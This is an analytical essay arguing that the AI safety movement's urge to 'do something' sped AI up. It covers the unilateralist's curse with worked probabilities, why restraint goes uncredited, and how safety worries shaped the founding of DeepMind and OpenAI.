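# The politician's syllogism in AI development: the argument that well-meant action speeds AI up

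## The politician's syllogism and how it is applied to AI

The politician's syllogism is the fallacious argument that "we must do something" and "this is something", so "we must do this". It comes from "Power to the People", a 1988 episode of the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. The prime minister wants to reform local government, and Sir Humphrey Appleby, the head of the civil service, discusses his worries about the plan with his retired predecessor, Sir Arnold Robinson. They compare the prime minister's reasoning to arguing that a dog is a cat because all cats have four legs and so does the dog. People have since quoted the joke in the British Parliament.

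Some critics of the AI safety movement see the same pattern in its history. People feared that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, felt that they had to do something, and did things that made such AI arrive sooner. It is unclear who first called this the politician's syllogism, but the complaint is almost as old as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied it to donors who had a great deal of money but no technical expertise. They therefore "did the one thing they could do" and gave the money to people they trusted, who in Hoffman's view used it to make the problem worse. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, wrote that "the belief that Something Must Be Done" holds the movement together more than any agreed plan does. A writer in Salon (2024) made a similar charge against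 the investor Jaan Tallinn, who warned that the race to build advanced AI could kill everyone and also helped fund that race.

### Why the inference fails, and what would repair it

Logicians call the fault in the cat argument an undistributed middle. All cats have four legs, but other animals can too, so a dog can have four legs without being a cat. "This is something" has the same weakness, because it only places an action among all the things one could do, most of which are useless or harmful.

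The fault can also be described as a mistake about duty. If the available actions are A, B and C, "we must do something" means that we have a duty to do A or B or C. The politician infers that we have a duty to do A, which doesn't follow. For example, a tenant who must pay the rent by cheque or bank transfer has no duty to pay by cheque in particular.

The argument needs another premise to work, namely that this action is better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. If V(x) is the expected value of the outcome when we choose x, this means that V(A) is greater than V(B), V(C) and V(nothing). "We must do A" then follows from this premise and the ordinary principle that one should choose the best available option.

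However, the repaired argument no longer needs its first premise, that "we must do something." If A is better than everything else on the list, we should do A whether or not anyone felt that something had to be done. If every available action is worse than doing nothing, the premise is false. Urgency doesn't support A in either case, so anyone defending A has to defend the claim that it is better than the alternatives.

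A may still be a good idea, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, and inaction should not be favoured by default. Sir Humphrey and Sir Arnold prefer inaction because action of any kind tends to weaken the civil service's hold on government. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error of assuming that standing still is safe. It argues that stasis has dangers too, so the choice is between two sets of risks, and people who agree that both are real can still disagree about whether to speed up or hold back.

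### What people fear, and the terms they use

The fear about AI is that a machine much more intelligent than any person might outcompete humans, just as humans outcompeted mastodons and Neanderthals by being more intelligent. Landau-Taylor lists the beliefs this argument requires: that such a "superintelligence" is possible, that current methods can produce it, that it would be more or less all-powerful by human standards, and that its goals would by default be hostile to human life. Its goals could be hostile without malice, since it could eliminate humanity while remaking the world for some other purpose.

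*The Problem* gives one reason to expect AI to pass the human level instead of settling near it. A developer can sometimes increase an AI's computing power tenfold just by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas nobody can enlarge a human brain that way. Hoffman adds that if an AI began improving itself faster than people could correct it, its builders would have one chance to get its goals right, and they would be more likely to fail if they were in a hurry.

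Landau-Taylor rates these beliefs anywhere from fairly likely to very unlikely. The heads of the leading companies have publicly taken the danger seriously. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* recounts that in May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

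Those three companies are frontier labs, meaning they build the most capable AI models of their day. They say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Landau-Taylor notes that people use the term for anything from a nearly omniscient machine to a chatbot that seldom makes things up.

Capabilities research tries to extend what an AI system can do, while alignment research tries to make the system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that this distinction lost most of its meaning in practice over the past decade, because so much of what researchers called alignment work made the models more capable.

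Acceleration here means any action that makes more capable AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, whatever the actor intended. Steering means changing what kind of AI people build, who builds it or what safeguards they use, rather than how soon it arrives. One action can do both. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing down dangerous AI" more broadly, to cover a general slowdown in progress, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers can show that they are safe. Under the definitions used here, the shift to safer work is steering even if overall progress stays just as fast.

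The words "than it otherwise would" refer to an action's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a company reaches some capability in 2030. If nobody else would have reached it before 2032, the company has accelerated AI by two years. If a rival would have reached it in 2030 anyway, the company has had no counterfactual effect on the date.

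### The argument in four steps

With those terms, the critics' case comes down to this:

1. People who fear AI feel bound to act.
2. The actions nearest to hand accelerate AI.
3. Acceleration without matching progress in safety is harmful.
4. So well-meant action tends to do harm.

The first step is a claim about motives, and some people in the field have supported it. Ngo writes that many people there "really want to pull some lever that feels important" and favour whatever arguments justify pulling it. He attributes this only partly to conscience. Big levers also tend to come with money and prestige, and he says that closeness to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. A researcher who had worked in the field since long before OpenAI and Anthropic existed gave Canadian parliamentarians a more sympathetic account of the companies' chiefs. According to the openparliament.ca transcript,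 this witness called them desperate and said that they believe they are a few years from building something that scares them, and that they would like someone to defuse the race but generally doubt that anyone can.

The structural part of the argument is in its second step. A rich person who is worried about AI can fund a laboratory, and an engineer can join or start one, without anybody else's consent. Jim Nielsen jokes about the result in *How AI Labs Proliferate*. In the joke, there are 14 competing AI labs, and critics who trust none of them with superintelligence decide to build it properly themselves, so there are soon 15.

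Landau-Taylor extends the step to people who don't build AI. He thinks that warning the public that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful also advertises it, and that entrepreneurs responded to the advertisement. He expects governments to respond in the same way, with a United States government that believed the warnings funding the technology for military use. He bases this forecast on his reading of how Washington has treated earlier technologies.

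In 2017, Hoffman thought OpenAI and DeepMind were probably working mostly on problems with little bearing on superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI did harm by drawing money, attention and talent away from long-term alignment research. If the labs were on the right track, he feared a race. Today's acceleration argument therefore depends a good deal on what the labs achieved later.

The listed premises don't fully support the conclusion. Even if people feel bound to act and the nearest actions all accelerate AI, people might still look further and choose better ones. The critics also need to claim that people mostly take the actions within reach. The politician's syllogism describes the bad reasoning that leads from "I must act" to the nearest action. The conclusion also requires that safety failed to keep pace in the cases at hand, a factual question that the third step leaves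 open.

Critics who say that the safety movement has damaged the world need the third step, that faster AI is harmful, to be true. Critics who say only that the movement has defeated its own purpose need to show just that its members believed this when they acted. Landau-Taylor mostly makes the weaker claim. He sees no good reason to expect AGI soon, and says that if he did expect it under present institutions, he would want it to come earlier, before those institutions decay further. Ngo, too, is not confident that faster progress in capabilities has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls pessimization, should not be trusted with great power.

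### Did anyone make the comparison?

Whether the label "politician's syllogism" is fair depends on whether the people concerned really skipped the missing premise. Landau-Taylor recalls that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the rationalist movement, an online community much concerned with AI risk, why they expected their awareness campaign to help when it could inspire people to speed up the research they feared. One of them headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, the best-known organisation working on the problem. By his account, both already knew the objection and agreed that the campaign might well make things worse, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks. If he remembers it correctly, this is close to a pure case of the fallacy, but it is one man's memory of two conversations, published 12 years later.

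Grace describes how people who feared AI left a whole class of options out of their comparison. In her experience, they spent years hoping to design a perfectly good superintelligence and dismissed attempts to slow AI down as hopelessly ambitious. She objects to the double standard, since technical alignment also looks enormously hard, yet people met that difficulty with enthusiasm. She adds that she saw only her own corner of a large community.

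Restraint is also easy to overlook because it produces little that others can see. In a comment on Ngo's post, a member of the research group ACS recalls that at a retreat in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to write out their thinking. The group published none of them and continued its theoretical work. He writes that it got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money and keeping staff.

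The leaders of the labs, by contrast, do compare alternatives. The forum post *williamkiely's shortform* quotes a book passage in which Hassabis explains why he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He says that only the signatories would have stopped, whereas a pause would need the whole world, including China, to take part and somebody to monitor it. He thinks a pause might even have made things worse. His reasoning may be wrong, but it is not the politician's syllogism, because he considers an alternative and gives reasons for rejecting it. However, he considers only one alternative here, and Grace lists many others, including persuading funders and researchers to stop, moving investment towards understanding existing models, restricting the supply of computing power, and publishing less.

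Such comparisons often assume that somebody will build AGI whatever one does. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch criticises this assumption in a position paper as technological determinism. If holding back achieves roughly nothing, almost any marginal improvement can justify taking part. In *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, Ngo calls this "jumping down the slippery slope". People are so certain of an outcome that they think their own contribution hardly counts, and so they become a significant cause of it.

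### Where the opposing views part company with the argument

Nobody in the dispute seriously denies the first step, that people who feared AI felt bound to act. People who defend building at the frontier deny the second step, at least in its counterfactual sense, arguing that others would have built the same systems at about the same time. They add that a careful lab also does the matching safety work, so the third step does not count against it. One reader of Ngo's retrospective says Anthropic has done more good alignment research than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place.

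Another group rejects the third step outright. They think faster AI is harmless or beneficial, for instance because it could bring better medicine in time to save people who would die if it were delayed.

Others accept that particular decisions turned out badly but reject the general rule. They deny that the nearest actions accelerate AI for structural reasons, so they reject the word "tends" in the conclusion. A commenter on the same post thinks Ngo gives too little weight to how bad people are at strategy in general. If that is right, the safety movement's errors need no special explanation, and better rules for deciding when to act might have prevented them.

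In a further reply in that discussion, a commenter accepts most of the argument but doubts that anyone blundered. The commenter suggests that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, so perhaps no feasible course would have produced a much better ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress. But this ratio, like the politician's syllogism, leaves out the option of building nothing, which would have advanced neither.

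## Why speeding AI up may be easier than steering it

The critics' second step is the claim that the most readily available actions accelerate AI. Without an underlying cause, it would be an odd coincidence for thousands of people with different aims and employers to choose the same kind of action. Critics explain the pattern mostly by the situation these people were in and partly by what they wanted, and some of these explanations are stronger than others.

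### Steps that suit almost any goal

A convergent action is a step that many actors with different goals find useful. Raising money is one example, since nearly anyone can do more with it. In AI, hiring talented people, buying computing power and building more capable models are also convergent. A company wants a stronger model because customers will pay for it. A defence ministry wants one before its rivals have it, and a medical charity hopes to use one to find new drugs. A safety researcher may want one too, to study the dangers directly or to have some say in how the industry behaves. All of them need money for chips and engineers.

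Ngo's examples in *What just happened?* involve people who worry about AI. Staff at Anthropic, he writes, sometimes justify their work as alignment research, sometimes as a way of beating OpenAI, and sometimes as a way of beating China or, increasingly, the Republicans. A better model helps with all of these very different aims. Safety advocates in Washington have worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. Several people in AI governance told Ngo they were considering a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values.

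One commenter on the post takes this to an extreme with an imaginary "Petrov Labs", apparently named after the Soviet officer who declined to report a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983. The commenter argues that even a lab with no wish to race commercially would have to keep up with the frontier to have any effect on safety. If that is right, an organisation founded out of dislike of the race would end up developing AI as fast as the labs that are racing.

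However, people with different aims may all seek money and talent without all speeding AI up. A campaign to halt AI also needs money and staff. Landau-Taylor reports that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, directed about $15 million in 2024 to small organisations working on AI policy, and many of the people it paid wanted AI to slow down. The argument also depends on the claim that most people spend what they raise on more capable models.

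Some safety work is convergent as well. A company can't sell a model that ignores its users or gets the company sued, so it has a commercial reason to pay for some alignment work. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI systems, says in his reply to Ngo that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But he adds that alignment is still secondary in the competition between companies, because a very smart model is valuable even if it isn't very aligned. Another commenter distinguishes problems that executives can easily see from those they can't. Companies have their own reasons to fix the first kind, but those reasons don't extend to dangerous problems that don't yet bother customers.

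The pull toward speeding AI up also depends on wanting what AI offers. One commenter contrasts the safety movement with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias. The commenter's impression is that these researchers simply don't like AI and use it less. The commenter thinks they seek influence as much as anyone does but don't advance capabilities by accident. This is only an impression, but it suggests that people who fear AI and also hope for a great deal from it are more likely to end up speeding it up than people who would be content without it.

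### One can start, but all must hold back

An actor who wants to speed AI up can usually begin alone, but holding the field back requires the agreement of others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed the consequences of this sort of imbalance in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their hypothetical cases, any of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the global temperature by almost 1°.

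The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of many actors can take a step alone, the one who most overrates it takes it. This can happen without anyone being selfish or reckless. The nations in the story all want what is best for everyone, and they are as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it. But the highest estimate determines the outcome, whereas a vote would have followed the middle one. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

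Suppose that a step is harmful and that N actors each decide independently whether to take it. If each actor has probability p of mistaking it for a good idea and going ahead, then all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 actors and a 5% chance of error for each, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

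| Chance that each actor goes ahead | 5 actors | 20 actors | 50 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

Bostrom and colleagues find a high chance that somebody goes ahead even with fewer actors, because they assume the step is less clearly harmful. In their example, it is harmful by about as much as a typical error of judgement, so each actor has roughly a 16% chance of getting it wrong. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

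Restraint therefore looks fragile. For 20 actors to all hold back with 90% reliability, each one's chance of going ahead can be no more than about 0.5%. Formal agreements that need every party's signature have the same problem, because any one party can block them. Bostrom and colleagues recall the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, and a single giantess refused. If each of 20 governments had a 5% chance of refusing to join a pause in AI development, the chance of at least one refusal would again be 64%.

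Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that is uncomfortably close to AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He thought this a threat to mankind and decided to tell nobody. Others may well have made the same discovery and also kept quiet. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. By this account, one man's worry was enough to set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he acted wrongly.

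How far this applies to AI depends on several assumptions. The first is that the actors err independently, and the formula is quite sensitive to it. The people who run AI labs read the same papers, hire from one another and in some cases used to work together. If the 20 actors formed five groups, each sharing one judgement, the 64% would fall to 23%. If all 20 shared a single judgement, it would be 5%. The curse therefore applies less well when actors converge, because those who go ahead for the same reasons are not making independent mistakes. The lower probability is little reassurance, though, because if a shared judgement is wrong, every actor makes the mistake.

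The formula also assumes that each actor acts on its own judgement alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that sensible actors wouldn't. In its example, researchers must each decide whether to publish a discovery that could be dangerous. Suppose that publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each researcher's private impression is right 75% of the time. A researcher who thinks publication is good should notice that her choice matters only if everyone else stays silent. If the others are following their own impressions, their silence means they all think publication is bad. With three researchers, that makes one favourable impression and two unfavourable ones, so the chance that publication is good is 25% and she should keep quiet.

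If everybody keeps quiet for this reason, nobody can tell from silence what the others think, so a researcher with a favourable impression might as well trust it after all. In the stable solution, such researchers publish only some of the time (about 15% with 15 researchers). A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with nearly 99% if each researcher acts on her own impression. If they talked to one another and took a majority vote, the figure would fall to about 2%.

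Bostrom and colleagues know that people could avoid the problem this way but doubt that they are rational enough to do so. The LessWrong post cites more encouraging evidence from a study of federal auctions, in which companies adjusted their bids impressively well for the risk that they would win by overestimating the value of what was for sale. But an AI lab has less reason to learn to make this adjustment. A company that bids too much for an oil field loses its own money, whereas if a lab wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe, much of the harm falls on other people.

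Another assumption is that a step has the same value whoever takes it. This is reasonable for sulphate particles, but people who defend building at the frontier deny it for AI, because they argue that it is better for a careful lab to go first. The curse also doesn't describe a race that is already under way. An actor who can see several rivals going ahead isn't acting where others have held back, and how much its own choice still matters is a separate dispute. The curse fits first moves better, such as founding a lab, publishing a technique or releasing a new kind of product.

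Society also has defences that the formula leaves out. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions often contain the problem. A researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because the drug would go through years of testing before reaching patients. He argues that the curse matters where no such filter exists, as with disasters too rare for anyone to have learned from them, badly regulated fields, and new technologies. He places future AI in all three categories, but not the AI of 2016. He also warns that a large technology company can release a product to so many people so quickly that regulators may be unable to withdraw it, even if it harms a large group.

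A more basic objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a rule of deferring to the group, since much progress came from people whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people in earlier centuries were usually far too deferential, so a push towards acting alone may have brought them closer to the right level of deference. That seems a fair answer, but it means that judging a field requires knowing how strongly it already discourages people from acting alone, as well as understanding the curse. Modern science and the technology industry mostly reward acting alone.

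The mechanism would fail if restraint didn't require everyone to hold back. Suppose that frontier AI depended on 20 irreplaceable suppliers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing to take part. The project would have a 64% chance of stalling, so the same arithmetic would favor caution. The mechanism would also fail if the actors agreed to be bound by a vote, though the result would depend heavily on who voted. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act precisely because they decided long ago that acting would be wrong. A vote among frontier labs would leave out everyone who had declined to start a lab. People dismissed slowing AI down partly because it would require coordinating so many others, and Grace thinks they did so too quickly. The arithmetic supports her insofar as it shows that separate decisions to hold back are unreliable but reveals little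 about what a binding agreement could do.

### Pushes that add up and pushes that cancel

People who want more capable AI may help each other even if they disagree about everything else, while people who want to steer AI may undo each other's work. Landau-Taylor gives examples of such conflicts. Some people in the safety movement want the law to require AI models to pass safety tests, while others denounce such tests as "safetywashing" that makes today's methods look adequate. Some want strict export controls so that Western countries keep their lead over China, but others want conciliation with China and an international treaty.

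Suppose 100 actors each have one unit of effort, and each spends 20% of it on making AI more capable and 80% on steering. The capability efforts all push the field forward, so they add up to 100 × 0.2 = 20. The steering efforts point in random directions on a plane, so they partly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of actors, so here it is 0.8 × √100 = 8. The field therefore typically moves two and a half times as far forward as sideways, even though the actors put four times as much effort into steering as into acceleration.

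The result reverses when enough actors agree on a direction. If half of them steer the same way, their efforts add up to 50 × 0.8 = 40, and the scattered efforts of the rest barely change the total. The field then turns twice as far as it advances. In this example, about 24 like-minded actors out of 100 are enough for steering to outweigh the common push.

The number of actors also matters, because the forward total grows in proportion to it while random steering grows only with its square root. With 10,000 actors the totals would be 2,000 and 80. With 16 they would be equal, and with four, steering would be larger, at 1.6 against 0.8, because so few efforts cancel less completely. This weakens the critics' argument if a handful of labs and governments decide most of what happens in AI. The example describes a broad movement of researchers, donors and campaigners better than the boards of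 three or four companies.

It also treats every unit of effort as equally effective, but a single law can bind a whole industry, and thousands of engineers can duplicate one another's work. Efforts to speed AI up also don't simply add together when one scarce input limits progress. If chips are the limit, training more researchers may hardly bring the next model closer. People in the field have used this argument to defend their own contributions, saying that something else would hold AI back anyway. Ngo replies that people worried about safety have found reasons to speed up each input in turn, so the supposed limit is always whatever nobody has worked on yet. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps".

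His most striking example is Situational Awareness, the investment firm of the former OpenAI safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production. Some commenters objected that Aschenbrenner openly wants the United States to race ahead, so he is hardly an example of someone who sped AI up unintentionally. They have a point about his intentions, but a forward push adds to the total whatever the intention behind it.

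Agreeing on one direction might not help the people who want to steer AI. A commenter on Ngo's post imagines merging about ten of the main safety organisations under one head, but isn't sure this would be an improvement. The head would decide matters such as how hostile to be towards the labs and whether to support openly released models. A reader of Landau-Taylor's essay doubts that there could be a single safety plan when more and more people with different outlooks are taking an interest in the subject. Such doubts are reasonable, because if nobody knows which direction is safe, scattered efforts at least avoid a large joint mistake. If 50 actors agree on the wrong policy, they move the field 40 units the wrong way.

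Both sides use energy policy as an example. Another commenter on Ngo's post cites the turn from nuclear power to renewables as proof that a movement can steer a technology, in this case by pressing on law, universities, industry and public opinion at once until researchers and investors changed course. Landau-Taylor calls opposition to nuclear power a disaster because it led to the building of coal plants. The two accounts are compatible, and together they show that a movement can agree on a direction, push hard enough to change an industry, and still get something it didn't want along the way.

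### Credit for the step not taken

When a lab releases a better model, it soon sees results. Customers pay for it, newspapers write about it and engineers apply for jobs. A lab that decides not to build the model has no results to show, and may never learn whether its decision mattered. Over time, people will probably drift towards work with visible results.

The fullest example is the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, which kept its ideas for improving language models to itself in 2023, as its member Jan Kulveit described in the comments on *What just happened?*. One idea was to give models room to write out their thinking. The group had also seen that software built around a model could make it more useful, and it had a broadly correct idea of why models were bad at doing long tasks by themselves.

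"The point is you get ~zero credit for steps not taken," Kulveit writes. He thinks that a version of ACS that had pursued the ideas might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Nobody can test that, but the ideas were sound, and giving models room to reason and building tools around them became standard practice. He later added that the actual group's trouble with money and staff was mainly from 2023 to 2025, and that since 2026 its funding has increased and it has been growing reasonably fast. He doesn't think the recovery changes his basic point.

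Even a careful historian can overlook restraint. Ngo originally wrote that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had been unwilling to hold back the 2020 paper on "scaling laws". That paper showed how predictably language models improve with size, and it did much to convince academics that AGI was plausible. One reader pointed out that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim. Because the paper is much better known than the delay, anyone judging Amodei by what is visible would make the same mistake.

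This also biases how people judge their own careers. Marks observes that the effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of not doing it, so reviews of past work tend to favour action, particularly action that leads to more power to act. This difference in visibility also affects reputations. Kulveit gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many admire for leaving OpenAI on principle and then warning about its conduct. Kulveit suggests that an even more far-sighted Kokotajlo might never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Another commenter adds that outsiders usually can't tell someone who turned down a lab from someone no lab would have hired.

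Others in the discussion say that their circles already reward restraint. Two report that having worked on capabilities at a lab counts heavily against a person among the people they know, and that they would rather invite a theorist who stayed away. The mechanism evidently varies between social groups, and it also varies over time. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalls that in 2018 the company guided researchers away from discussing existential risk in public, and that supporting safety work later improved a person's standing there.

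One proposal for how a community could deliberately credit restraint is for researchers to post a cryptographic fingerprint of an idea, which reveals nothing at the time but later proves that they had it. A researcher who had considered doing this found that proving he had a good version of an idea would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, all for something he doesn't intend to use. Anyone can also claim to have refrained. One commenter remarks, "I'm not doing stuff all the time," and suggests that it would be easier to assign blame for harmful steps than praise for omitted ones. But assigning blame would require some agreement about which steps were harmful, and the two sides dispute that.

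Ngo's answer is that groups that notice the steps people decline to take will achieve more of their aims in the long run, even if they stay small. He may be right, but until then they would have to survive on less money than their rivals. The mechanism fails more reliably where somebody pays for restraint, as a funder could have done for ACS in 2023, or where the law penalises recklessness. Even then it can be hard to know what the restraint achieved. A researcher who urged the open research group EleutherAI not to publicise an early method of getting models to reason step by step now says he can't tell whether this made any difference, and isn't sure he would do it again.

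### The wish to do something important

Convergence, the curse, cancellation and missing credit would all apply even to people with perfectly good motives. Landau-Taylor and Ngo think motives made things worse, though they describe somewhat different ones.

Landau-Taylor argues that people united mainly by the belief that something must be done tend to back half-finished plans, which relieve their anxiety without achieving their purpose. Such a movement is also easy to exploit, because it has no agreed policy to check newcomers' proposals against. He thinks this happened repeatedly. The labs drew away the movement's researchers and money, and people with unrelated political aims took over the name "AI safety" so completely that its original users gave it up.

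Ngo thinks the problem lies more with individuals. In his view, besides money and prestige, a fear of not living up to their potential may draw them to positions of influence. People can easily find sincere arguments for taking the job they already want, because the future could go in a great many ways, and in at least one of them that job turns out to be the best thing for the world. He gives himself as an example. While writing his history, he discovered that he had once downvoted one of the few posts before ChatGPT that raised the question of criticising the AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

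Kulveit thinks people's beliefs shift without argument, until the well-paid option looks harmless or even helpful. In his view, hardly anybody decides to help kill everyone for a pile of money, and being intelligent only helps people justify their choice better. Another commenter replies that he could probably earn ten times his income in a capabilities job but doesn't take one because he would rather not die. Kulveit accepts that some people can hold out in this way, and says he knows of tens of them.

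This kind of bias would worsen the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues assume that people are as likely to underrate a step as to overrate it. If a wish for impact made everyone too hopeful by half the size of a typical error, each actor's chance of wrongly going ahead in their example would rise from about 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of four actors did so would rise from 50% to 77%. A small shared bias can do a lot of damage because only the most hopeful actor has to go ahead.

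Claims about motive are hard to test, and some of the evidence counts against Ngo's. Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton, whose work at OpenAI he criticises, left for a small organisation doing theoretical alignment research. As one commenter says, that is surprising if they were at OpenAI because they wanted large-scale influence. Ngo answers that the rewards of working at a lab diminish after a few years, so departures are only weak evidence against his view. He may be right, but an explanation that fits both joining and leaving is hard to refute. Another reader remarks that Ngo's criticisms have brought him a good deal of status, but that doesn't make them false.

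Another, less flattering explanation is that many people in the safety movement simply like AI. A commenter recalls that LessWrong, where much of the movement took shape, grew out of a community that hoped superintelligence would cure death. People with that background might be delighted by a new capability even while they feared where it led. This would explain a lot of careless acceleration, even if none of them needed to feel important.

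Most people in the field may not be like this. An outsider to AI alignment comments that competitive fields tend to promote people who seek power, so those at the top could be lever-pullers even if the average researcher is not. In that case, the diagnosis would be right about the decisions that mattered, but it would be unfair to nearly everyone else in the field.

People who want to do something important about AI may choose very different actions. One commenter gave up his job to help lead the German branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful models, and says he has hardly any money now. He clearly feels that something must be done. The same feeling leads other people to join frontier labs, where the work is well paid, the results show quickly and nobody else has to agree first.

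## How safety worries helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who feared advanced AI helped to start all three labs between 2009 and 2021. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) drew on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for *Ego, fear and money*, published in the New York Times. They wrote that the people most afraid of AI "decided they should be the ones to build it". Emails from a lawsuit and books by the journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby now allow a closer check of that description. It fits OpenAI well, Anthropic with some qualifications, and DeepMind least.

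### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Much of their worry about AI's dangers came from Legg. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes him as an early member of LessWrong who gave talks on the dangers of AGI before the company existed. In a 2011 interview on the same site, when he had been trying to build AI for about a year, Legg called it his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

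DeepMind's founders went to America to raise money. In a *Book Review* of Mallaby's history, the blog Millicosm recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superintelligent machines. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran the conference. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already warning that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel. Metz and colleagues describe Hassabis walking into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco townhouse and realising that he was in luck. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, who had made his fortune co-founding Skype, later bought a stake of about 1%.

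Yudkowsky had first wanted to hasten "the singularity", the moment when machines would overtake people, but he had turned to making AI friendly some years before he introduced Hassabis to Thiel (Hagey, 2025). Nobody in these accounts suggests that he made the introduction to speed AI up. It took him almost no effort and needed nobody else's consent.

Fear of AI doesn't seem to have motivated Thiel to invest, though. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The company ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked spending his time on fundraising. The founders asked for safeguards as part of the sale, and Google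 agreed to set up an ethics board.

So the people who feared AI gave DeepMind an introduction, some of its money and one of its founders, but probably not its purpose. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, describes safety as a founding condition for Hassabis, but also says he was too competitive to quit. He might well have started an AI company even without friends who worried about AI. It is harder to say whether he would have found another investor in 2010, since he had trouble raising money even after Thiel had backed him.

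Legg kept warning about AGI while trying to build it. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently set up two teams. One worked on AGI safety. The other was a secretive group that worked on creating AGI, and some of Ngo's friends nicknamed it the "danger team". It trained AI agents to control bodies in simulated worlds, and for a while it developed a huge world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by reliving parts of evolution, including hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of Gaia. Both teams had trouble recruiting, because few of their colleagues took AGI seriously enough to want to build it or worry about it.

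### The emails that led to OpenAI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Thousands of people signed an open letter that called for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial" but did not ask anyone to build AI more slowly. DeepMind's founders and the entrepreneur Elon Musk signed it, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research.

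Four months later, on 25 May, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people who built it would get start-up-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and both *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduce Altman's message.

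Altman's reasoning isn't quite the politician's syllogism, because he considered an alternative, stopping AI altogether, though he gave it only two sentences. He didn't mention slowing AI down or pressing Google to be more careful. His conclusion also assumes that the new project would be safer than Google's and that a second serious competitor would not make Google hurry. He may have had reasons for believing both, but he didn't put them in the email. He was pitching an idea to a very rich man who already distrusted Google, so the email is better evidence of what he expected to persuade Musk than of what he privately believed.

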